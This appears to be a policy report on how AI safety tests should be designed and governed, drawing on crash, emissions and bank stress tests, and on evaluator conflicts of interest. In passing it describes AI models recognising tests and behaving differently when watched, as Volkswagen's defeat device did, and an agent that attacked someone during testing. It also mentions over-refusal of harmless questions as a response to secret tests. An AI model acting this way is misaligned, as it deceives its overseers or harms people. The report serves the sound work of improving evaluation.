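Hidden questions also make it harder to plan a release. The earlier gate allows 4 failures in 200 safeguard scenarios. A developer can run public scenarios first and be fairly sure of the result, but if the scenarios are hidden, a model that fails 1% of the time in real use still has about a 5% chance of failing the gate. Halving the model's failure rate reduces that chance to less than half a percent. The uncertainty is useful because it gives the developer a reason to do this extra work, which makes the model safer.

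Uncertainty about dates, pass marks or extra rounds of testing has no such benefit. Better safeguards don't help a company decide when to reserve computing power or what to promise its customers. This is a problem for developers whose models go through the secret US review.

A gate that is too unpredictable may also discourage developers of safe models from entering the market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, analyze when a regulator can keep unsafe providers out without losing safe ones, even though chance affects every test result. In their model, a provider pays to enter the market, and its test results limit what it can earn, so it enters only if it expects a profit. Suppose building a model and getting it tested costs 80, and releasing it earns 100. If the gate wrongly blocks more than a fifth of safe models, their developers will lose money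 on average. A large company can spread this risk over several releases, but one blocked model could ruin a start-up.

The researchers prove that a regulator can perfectly separate passing models from failing ones only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. Separate pass marks for different hazards can violate this condition. Suppose the regulator allows failure rates of up to 3% on hacking requests and 3% on bioweapons requests. One model fails on 5% of hacking requests and no others, and a second fails on 5% of bioweapons requests and no others. A company that sends each user request to either model with equal probability would fail on 2.5% of each kind and pass, although neither model would pass alone. To prevent this, the regulator would have to reject some services that meet both marks.

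A tester can reduce the burden on developers without revealing the hidden questions by publishing the pass mark, testing dates and retest rules, and by committing to a deadline for its results. If it also released a practice set from the same pool, like AILuminate's, a company that hadn't trained on that set could estimate its chance of passing before choosing a launch date.

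## Evidence from crash tests, emissions tests and bank stress tests

In Lazear's model, firms fix what an announced test covers and neglect the rest. Carmakers and banks have faced official tests for decades, so researchers can check whether they behaved this way.

| Test | Public before the test | What depends on the result | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ratings | The full protocol | The car's rating, which buyers see | Strengthened the parts of the car that the test hits |
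| Laboratory emissions tests | The full driving cycle | Permission to sell the car, and often its tax | Tuned cars to the cycle, and in Volkswagen's case cheated |
| US bank stress tests | The scenario and part of the models | How much capital the bank needs | Bought protection that worked mainly in the test, and sued to see the models |

### Crash tests

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars from zero to five stars, publishes its protocols in full, including the speed of each crash, the positions of the dummies and the scoring. A poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market, because legal approval is separate. The rating influences carmakers through buyers' choices, so it gives them a weaker incentive than a release gate would.

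Euro NCAP's latest protocols took effect in 2026, and Euro NCAP (2025) calls them its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. They group the tests into four stages: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people in a crash, and helping them afterwards. Euro NCAP now plans to update the protocols every three years. It published the new ones on its website the year before they took effect, so carmakers had time to prepare (fire services' association CTIF, *Euro NCAP has published the new 2026 Safety Rating Protocols for vehicles*). The first two cars tested under the new rules earned five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*.

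Euro NCAP has made one of its published tests harder to rehearse. Many cars show the driver the current speed limit. Euro NCAP used to check this feature on a test track and now also checks it on real roads, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article from a European road safety group. Carmakers can read the scoring rules, but they can't easily tune a car for every sign the testers will pass.

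Preparing for the published tests seems to have made cars safer. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared Euro NCAP's ratings with injuries in two-car crashes in Sweden. People in five-star cars were about 10% less likely to be injured than people in two-star cars, and about 23% less likely to be seriously injured or killed. They were about 68% less likely to be killed, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Five-star cars may have been newer and better in ways the tests didn't measure, which could explain part of the difference.

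The benefits don't always extend to crashes the test leaves out. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. This imitates hitting a tree, a pole or the corner of another car. According to Green Car Reports, many carmakers were unprepared but quickly adapted their cars.

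The institute then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated "good", the top rating, on the driver's side. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for the top rating again. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* lists the Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 as "acceptable", the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester as "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 as "poor". The driver-side ratings take into account how well the cabin keeps its shape, the injury risk measured with the dummy, and how the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement (Mueller and Nolan, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, 2016).

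Six of the seven cars protected the passenger less well than the driver in the same kind of crash, as Lazear's model predicts when the tester announces which side it will hit. Seven cars are a small sample, and the results don't prove that any company deliberately neglected passengers. The Tucson also shows that a carmaker can do well on a driver-side test without leaving the other side weak.

IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side test in 2017. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The revision seems to have worked, though it came five years after the first test. IIHS could instead have announced in 2012 that it would choose the side at random on the day of each test. Each car would still have needed only one crash, but a carmaker that strengthened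 only one side would have had an even chance of a bad result.

### Emissions tests

Until 2017, every new type of car in the EU had to pass a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds, covering 11 kilometers in just under 20 minutes. The test was a release gate, because a type of car that exceeded the pollutant limits could not go on sale. It also measured carbon dioxide emissions, which determined the car's tax in many countries and counted toward each manufacturer's target.

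The sequence of speeds stayed the same for two decades, and its results became steadily less realistic. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compared the official figures with the fuel that about a million cars used in everyday driving. It found that cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42% more in 2015.

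Driving habits can't have changed enough to explain this. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test in ways the rules allowed, such as choosing tires that rolled easily and starting with a full battery. They also added technology that helped more in the laboratory than on the road. For example, a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves a lot of fuel in a test where the car stands still almost a quarter of the time.

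Volkswagen went further and broke the law with software that turned its diesel cars' emissions controls fully on only during tests. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. US regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

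According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Keeping the test's sequence of speeds secret would have removed one of these clues, but a steering wheel that never turned would still have revealed the test. AI models that recognize tests they have never seen probably rely on similar signs that their surroundings are artificial.

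The EU began requiring an additional test on public roads for new types of car in September 2017. Testers drive a car fitted with portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes in a city, in the country and on a motorway. The EU publishes the permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, but the traffic and weather vary from trip to trip. Regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and lowered this to about 1.5 times in 2020. Later roadside measurements showed that diesel cars approved under these rules were much cleaner than older ones.

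The EU introduced a longer and more realistic laboratory test for carbon dioxide, but set no limit on emissions on the road. In 2024, the European Commission reported on cars registered in 2021, using data from their built-in fuel meters. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times theirs. The new test was better than the old one for ordinary cars, but very misleading for plug-in hybrids, because their official figures were based on owners charging them far more often than they did.

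### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

A bank's *capital* is its own money, which absorbs losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses an annual stress test to estimate whether large banks have enough capital to survive a severe recession. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, the test has two essential parts, a scenario that describes what happens to the economy and models that estimate each bank's resulting losses.

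In the 2026 scenario, unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by 30% and the stock market falls by 58%. *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual 'stress test'* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the models projected $708 billion in loan losses. The banks' combined capital would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% of their risk-weighted assets. The legal minimum is 4.5% plus buffers that differ from bank to bank.

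The test determines one of these buffers. The Federal Reserve calculates it by adding a year of planned dividends to the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio, and sets it at 2.5% if the result is lower. For example, a bank whose ratio falls by 3 percentage points and whose dividends equal 0.5 points needs a buffer of 3.5%. Added to the 4.5% minimum requirement, this means the bank needs capital of at least 8%, and the largest banks need more. A bank with too little capital may have to cut dividends or stop buying back its shares.

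A bank can therefore gain from gaming the test even if it is certain to pass. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, lowering its capital buffer by a tenth of a percentage point frees $1 billion. By contrast, an AI developer whose model already passes the release test gains nothing from a better score.

The Federal Reserve publishes the stress-test scenario and each bank's results, but until 2018 it described its models only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it disclosed some equations and key variables and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios.

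Partial secrecy didn't stop banks from gaming the stress tests. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who wants to keep the models secret, gives an example in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the test's. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing the contracts at prices they soon couldn't afford. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr expects publication to lead to more of it, but these banks needed only a rough idea of the scenario.

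### The dispute over publishing the models

In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would disclose its stress-test models and ask for public comment on them. Bank trade groups sued it the same month. They objected to the secrecy of a test that sets binding requirements, and wanted a chance to comment on the models and scenarios before the Federal Reserve used them. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) published proposals covering the models, the rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenario.

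Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of bank supervision, complained that results swung widely from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose publisher was among the plaintiffs. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, her colleague Waller (2025) argued that publication would make the stress-test process fairer and that comments would improve the models. Kupiec makes a scientific case too in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, pointing out that outsiders can't check the accuracy of confidential models and using data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate ones could be costly.

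Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposals. In the speech, he had called full disclosure "the equivalent of handing out the questions to the test in advance". His dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), makes several further objections:

- Banks could shift into assets whose risks the models underestimate. If many of them chose the same assets, the whole financial system would become more fragile.
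- Banks would object to the parts of the models that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test.
- Updating the models would take longer, because every important change would need public comment.
- If publication turned out to be a mistake, the Federal Reserve could not make the models secret again.

Barr cites the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that finance American mortgages, as a precedent for a test that became too rigid. That test missed the growing risks before the 2008 crisis. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator had published the test's model and then left it largely unchanged for years. This is evidence against publishing a test without revising it, but a secret model that nobody updated could have failed in the same way.

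Barr also calculated that the proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk would have made banks look safer in the 2024 and 2025 tests, raising their projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. This increase comes from changing the models, not from publishing them, and the Federal Reserve expected a fourth model to offset most of it. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model relies partly on the banks' own estimates. Nobody has yet measured how much banks game the published models, and Barr complained that the proposal didn't attempt an estimate.

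In February 2026, the Federal Reserve adopted scenarios very similar to the ones it had proposed. It also kept the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). All 32 banks passed the 2026 test, but the results didn't change their buffers. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, Barr called this the stagnation he had predicted.

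The Federal Reserve's governors approved the final rules for its stress test reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to reduce the yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

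Averaging alone could account for that reduction. Each new result changes the two-year average by half the difference between it and the one it replaces. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. The Federal Reserve could therefore have made requirements steadier by averaging results, without publishing the models.

In early December, the trade groups decided to withdraw their lawsuit, according to 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial news site. They said the Federal Reserve now discloses the models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test. The banks have largely won, but it will take years, and perhaps a recession, to find out whether Barr was right.

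Barr had instead proposed that the Federal Reserve stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. It would set the buffers by a published rule and keep the test as a flexible way to look for weaknesses. It could then keep the test's models secret without a legal duty to ask for comments on them. Barr concedes that a general rule fits each bank's particular risks less well.

### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

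Keeping a stress test's model secret can also do harm, because banks that fear failing may avoid loans and other investments that would benefit society. But if the regulator reveals the model, banks game it. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyzes this tradeoff mathematically.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank can make many kinds of loan and knows which are sound, meaning good for society. The regulator relies on an imperfect model, and so accepts 80% of the sound kinds and 40% of the unsound ones. The bank earns 1 on any kind of loan the regulator accepts and loses some amount on any kind the regulator rejects.

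If the model is public, the bank makes exactly the loans that the model accepts, including 40% of the unsound kinds. If the model is secret, the bank must weigh the chance of acceptance against the loss from a rejection. When that loss is 2, the bank expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on a sound loan and to lose 0.8 on an unsound one, so it makes only the sound loans. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the loss.

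| Loss on a rejected loan | Loans made if the model is public | Loans made if the model is secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% of sound kinds, 40% of unsound | All kinds |
| 2 | 80% of sound kinds, 40% of unsound | All sound kinds, no unsound |
| 5 | 80% of sound kinds, 40% of unsound | None |

Secrecy works best in the middle row. In the last row, the bank makes no loans, even though most sound ones would have passed. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can prevent this by making the test easier. If the model in the example accepted 90% of the sound kinds of loan and 60% of the unsound kinds, a bank facing a loss of 5 would again make all the sound loans and none of the unsound ones.

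Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be better than complete secrecy if banks have a large appetite for risk or if it isn't very costly for a bank to run short of capital. The first row of the table shows a bank with a large appetite for risk. It isn't afraid of failing, so under secrecy it makes even the unsound loans that the model will reject. If the model were public, the bank would at least avoid those loans.

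In Lazear's model, by contrast, a large penalty makes a secret test more effective, because the only way to respond is to fix more hazards. A bank can also respond by giving up useful business. Similarly, an AI developer that fears a secret safeguard test may train its chatbot to refuse harmless questions about medicine or computer security. China's standard guards against this with its separate set of questions that the model should answer. A tester with secret questions could include such a set too, and say so in the published design.

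Making the test easier is a riskier solution for AI than for banks. An easier test does no harm if a bank still makes only sound loans to be safe, even though the test would have accepted unsound ones. But an AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous, so it may release a dangerous model that passes an easier test.

### What carries over to AI models

Published crash tests work well partly because a carmaker has to change the car's structure, belts or airbags to get a better result, and these changes also protect people in real crashes of the same kind. Software can make a car behave differently during a test than afterwards, as Volkswagen's did. AI models are more like that software, because they can learn the answers to published questions and may behave differently when they recognize a test. The good record of crash tests is therefore only weak evidence that a published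 AI test would make models safer.

The lessons from the car tests' failures apply more readily to AI. IIHS found weaknesses by running a familiar test on the other side of the car, and an AI tester can similarly change the language, the tools or the kind of user in a published scenario. The EU's road test shows that a regulator can publish the rules and still keep the exact conditions unpredictable. But testing a car on a public road does little extra harm, whereas an AI agent tested on the real internet may attack someone, as Claude Mythos 5 did in July.

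Researchers could check Euro NCAP's ratings because the police and hospitals record injuries, and they caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because instruments can measure exhaust. Some harms from AI, such as fraud, may also become countable. The catastrophes that dangerous-capability tests are meant to prevent are closer to banking crises, which are too rare to provide much data. A regulator who waits for data on these catastrophes before correcting a faulty test may get it only after a disaster.

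AI developers also release new products faster than carmakers do. Euro NCAP's three-year cycle suits an industry that takes years to design a car, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Test scenarios fixed for three years would be out of date for most of that time, and even the Federal Reserve's yearly round of comments would be too slow.

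## What testers gain and lose under each regime

IIHS can buy and crash any car it wants, and the Federal Reserve can order a bank to hand over its records. Most people who test AI models have less power. They depend on developers for access, money or future jobs, or on other researchers for recognition, and this affects how they test and what they publish.

### What each kind of tester wants

An academic who writes a public test benefits when other researchers use and cite it. But a test can be well known and widely cited without measuring what it's supposed to measure. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 tests of language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and nearly half offered no evidence or argument that they measured it. Critics can at least find such faults when a test is published.

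A private firm can sell a secret test because nobody else can run it. But its best customers may be the companies it tests, as with Scale AI. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has more complicated ties to developers. In November 2026, OpenAI named it one of four outside assessors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of testers' rules on conflicts of interest, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The work may well be useful, but a firm with these ties shouldn't decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic may release a model.

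Outside testers, such as METR and Apollo Research, need developers to keep inviting them. Suppose a tester hopes to examine a company's next ten models, and a harsh report would add 30 percentage points to the chance that the company drops it for good. The tester would then lose three future tests on average by writing the harsh report, which is a strong reason to soften it. Being dropped matters less with a published test, because the tester can still run it as an ordinary customer once the model is out.

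| Tester | What it needs | With a published test | With a confidential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic author | Use and citations | Many users, and critics who find mistakes | Few users |
| Private firm | Sales | Little to sell except service | A product to sell, and room to favor clients |
| Invited outsider | Access to the next model | Can repeat the test after release | Can do nothing without an invitation |

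Testers who depend on access still publish unwelcome findings. In November, METR reported on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. The report worried many in the field, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But Bak-Coleman, linking to METR's own disclosures, notes that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

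### Who could see FrontierMath

Developers also have the money to pay for a good secret test. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI kept nearly all of the problems off the internet so that developers couldn't train on them.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had solved no more than about 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper saying that OpenAI had supported the work. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI had kept it from disclosing this earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

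After a public complaint in January 2025, Epoch AI gave a fuller account. OpenAI, which was announcing the score, had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems, which were secret from almost everyone else, and to their solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Branford and Kraft stress that OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal.

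Epoch AI conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about OpenAI's funding. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test itself and scored the model at about 10%. OpenAI's own higher score doesn't show that it had trained on the problems, because the released model was a different version, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems. Epoch AI then added a harder section, again with OpenAI's money, but this time it disclosed the terms. OpenAI can see 28 of the section's 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20.

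Twenty withheld problems are better than none, but too few to catch modest cheating. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its scores on the withheld and shared problems will typically differ by about 13 percentage points through luck alone. Branford and Kraft think the original deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong, since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But a release decision could not rely on a test whose answers the developer owns.

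### The terms of an invitation

In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas of assessment and seven principles for how it wants outside assessors to work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would try to get past the company's safeguards and examine its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of some activity. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions.

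Delaying publication to give the developer time for repairs makes sense for a working jailbreak, which attackers could use the day it was published. There is less reason to delay a finding that a safety case rests on weak evidence, because attackers gain little from knowing that. If the developer can release the model while it works on the fix, users will get the model before the warning. A rule could prevent this by barring release until the assessor has published at least its conclusion.

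Testers had published their own terms four days earlier in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter is about *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company. The forum has twelve member organizations, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

The table compares the letter with the terms Transluce and OpenAI agreed on for a six-week pilot starting in December, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

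| Subject | What the forum asks for | What Transluce agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with developers | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redactions | For a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
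| Unreleased models | Public findings, subject only to those redactions | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Conflicts of interest | Testers disclose and mitigate them | OpenAI approves the staff and can screen them for conflicts |

The rule on unreleased models matters most for release decisions. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an internal model, it can warn OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted report. Transluce can't publish those results, but it can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

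*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The right to describe such limits is valuable because it lets readers judge a report even when they can't see the evidence.

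Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

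Reporters have also questioned how ready the testers are. An earlier NPR story, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), raises doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. A CalMatters story, republished by News From The States as *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

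### When a tester should step aside

The forum's letter doesn't require testers with a conflict of interest to withdraw. The forum's more detailed December 2025 standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist question on whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that a person who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. AEF-1 also has a general clause on disclosing conflicts, so a conscientious tester might mention the offer anyway.

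Medicine and science have stricter rules that AI testers could copy. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI testing team could likewise let a former employee of the developer explain its systems but not help write the conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the protocols for its pilots.

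A tester can refuse developers' money and still have other ties to the AI industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, reports that many of the forum's members share staff, board members and donors with AI companies or with effective altruism, a movement that has financed much research on AI safety. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some testers have been attacked for these ties. Bak-Coleman also criticizes AEF-1 for letting testers' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A tester could therefore depend on a donor who profits when the developer does well.

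### An experiment with pollution auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who chooses and pays a tester. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain polluting plants had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

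The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in one group continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

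Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

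Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that their incentives, rather than a lack of skill, had corrupted the audits. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each would achieve alone.

### Honest testers and secret questions

All four changes could work with a confidential AI test, because none of them required telling the plants or the public more about the audits.

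Random assignment removes the reward for being lenient. In the earlier example, the tester would no longer lose three future tests for writing a harsh report, because the developer wouldn't choose the next tester. But finding enough qualified testers is difficult. If only two organizations can test for biological weapons, each will expect to meet the same developer again, and choosing between them at random won't make either much harder to predict.

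A central fund is probably the easiest to copy, because its manager doesn't need to see any questions. FrontierMath shows that the fund should pay for building the test as well as running it. Otherwise, the developer may end up owning the questions.

Spot checks need more preparation because the second tester has to get the hidden questions and exactly the same version of the model. But even occasional checks can deter cheating. If the first tester falsifies five results and the second repeats a random fifth of all results, there is about a 67% chance that at least one false result will be repeated. For a dangerous-capability test, the second tester should also put more effort into elicitation.

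Paying testers a bonus for accuracy works only where their results can be checked against a correct answer. Engineers can check a reading of chimney smoke by measuring it again, but nobody can yet check that way whether a model would deceive its developer. The bonus would therefore suit automated tests better than expert judgments.

These devices encourage testers to report their findings honestly. They don't show that the test measures danger, so someone other than the tester still has to examine its design. In Gujarat, the regulator had already decided what the auditors should measure and set the limits. It could also punish plants that exceeded them, which is probably why more honest reports led to less pollution.

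### A standards body and auditors by New Year

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI in an essay in July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it through fees, and a federal agency oversees it. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

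Such a body could put most of the Gujarat system into practice by collecting fees from all developers, assigning the testers, and sending a second team to repeat some of the work. But if the developers that pay for it also run it, they could agree on easy tests, so it would need an overseer they don't control. It would also need power over its members, since a developer could leave a voluntary body. FINRA, for example, can fine brokers or expel them from the business. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also requires measurement standards, a duty to fix the problems that testers find, and clear responsibilities.

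Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient. But they gain if a competitor's release is late, and they would learn the competitor's secrets. They might also go easy on each other to avoid retaliation.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The promise follows from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's four pilots meet its commitments under the accord, but not that they meet Altman's stronger promise of access.

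Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund testers, because safety claims now rely on tests by developers or by testers the developers choose. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly recommends copying Germany's TÜV inspection associations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, before an AI disaster forces governments to act.

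| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce pays its staff, OpenAI the computing costs | Readers of the report, and a board committee that sees all of it |
| Auditors promised to the White House | Each company, unless the government adds rules | Each company, unless the government adds rules | Undecided |
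| Industry body modeled on FINRA | Undecided, but the body could assign testers | Probably its members, through fees | Probably a federal agency |
| Clearinghouse | Undecided, but from an accredited list | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, through accreditation |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Independent engineers |

The White House could improve its plan without waiting for a new institution. The six companies could pay equal shares into one fund, and the government could draw each company's auditor from a list of qualified organizations, excluding any with a recent financial tie to that company. A second auditor could then repeat part of the work. The test questions could stay confidential from both the companies and the public.

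## The secret US testing framework of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government began reviewing some advanced AI models before their general release. It showed the rules to a few AI companies but not to the public. Supporters of confidential testing mostly want to keep a test's questions secret, and sometimes its results. The government has also withheld how it defines the models it reviews, which companies take part and the program's legal basis. The program is the closest arrangement in use to a fully confidential test, so it is a good case for examining whether anyone can hold evaluators to account when their standard is secret.

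### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order is public. It instructs federal agencies and places no duties on companies. Section 3 assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks).

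The first task was to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber work, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. The agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

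The second task was to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

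The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order sets no pass mark for release. The threshold determines only whether a model is covered, and the order doesn't specify what happens if tests show that a covered model is dangerous. Under Section 3, the order also doesn't authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. On paper, a developer can therefore refuse to take part, or let the government test a model for 30 days and then release it whatever the result.

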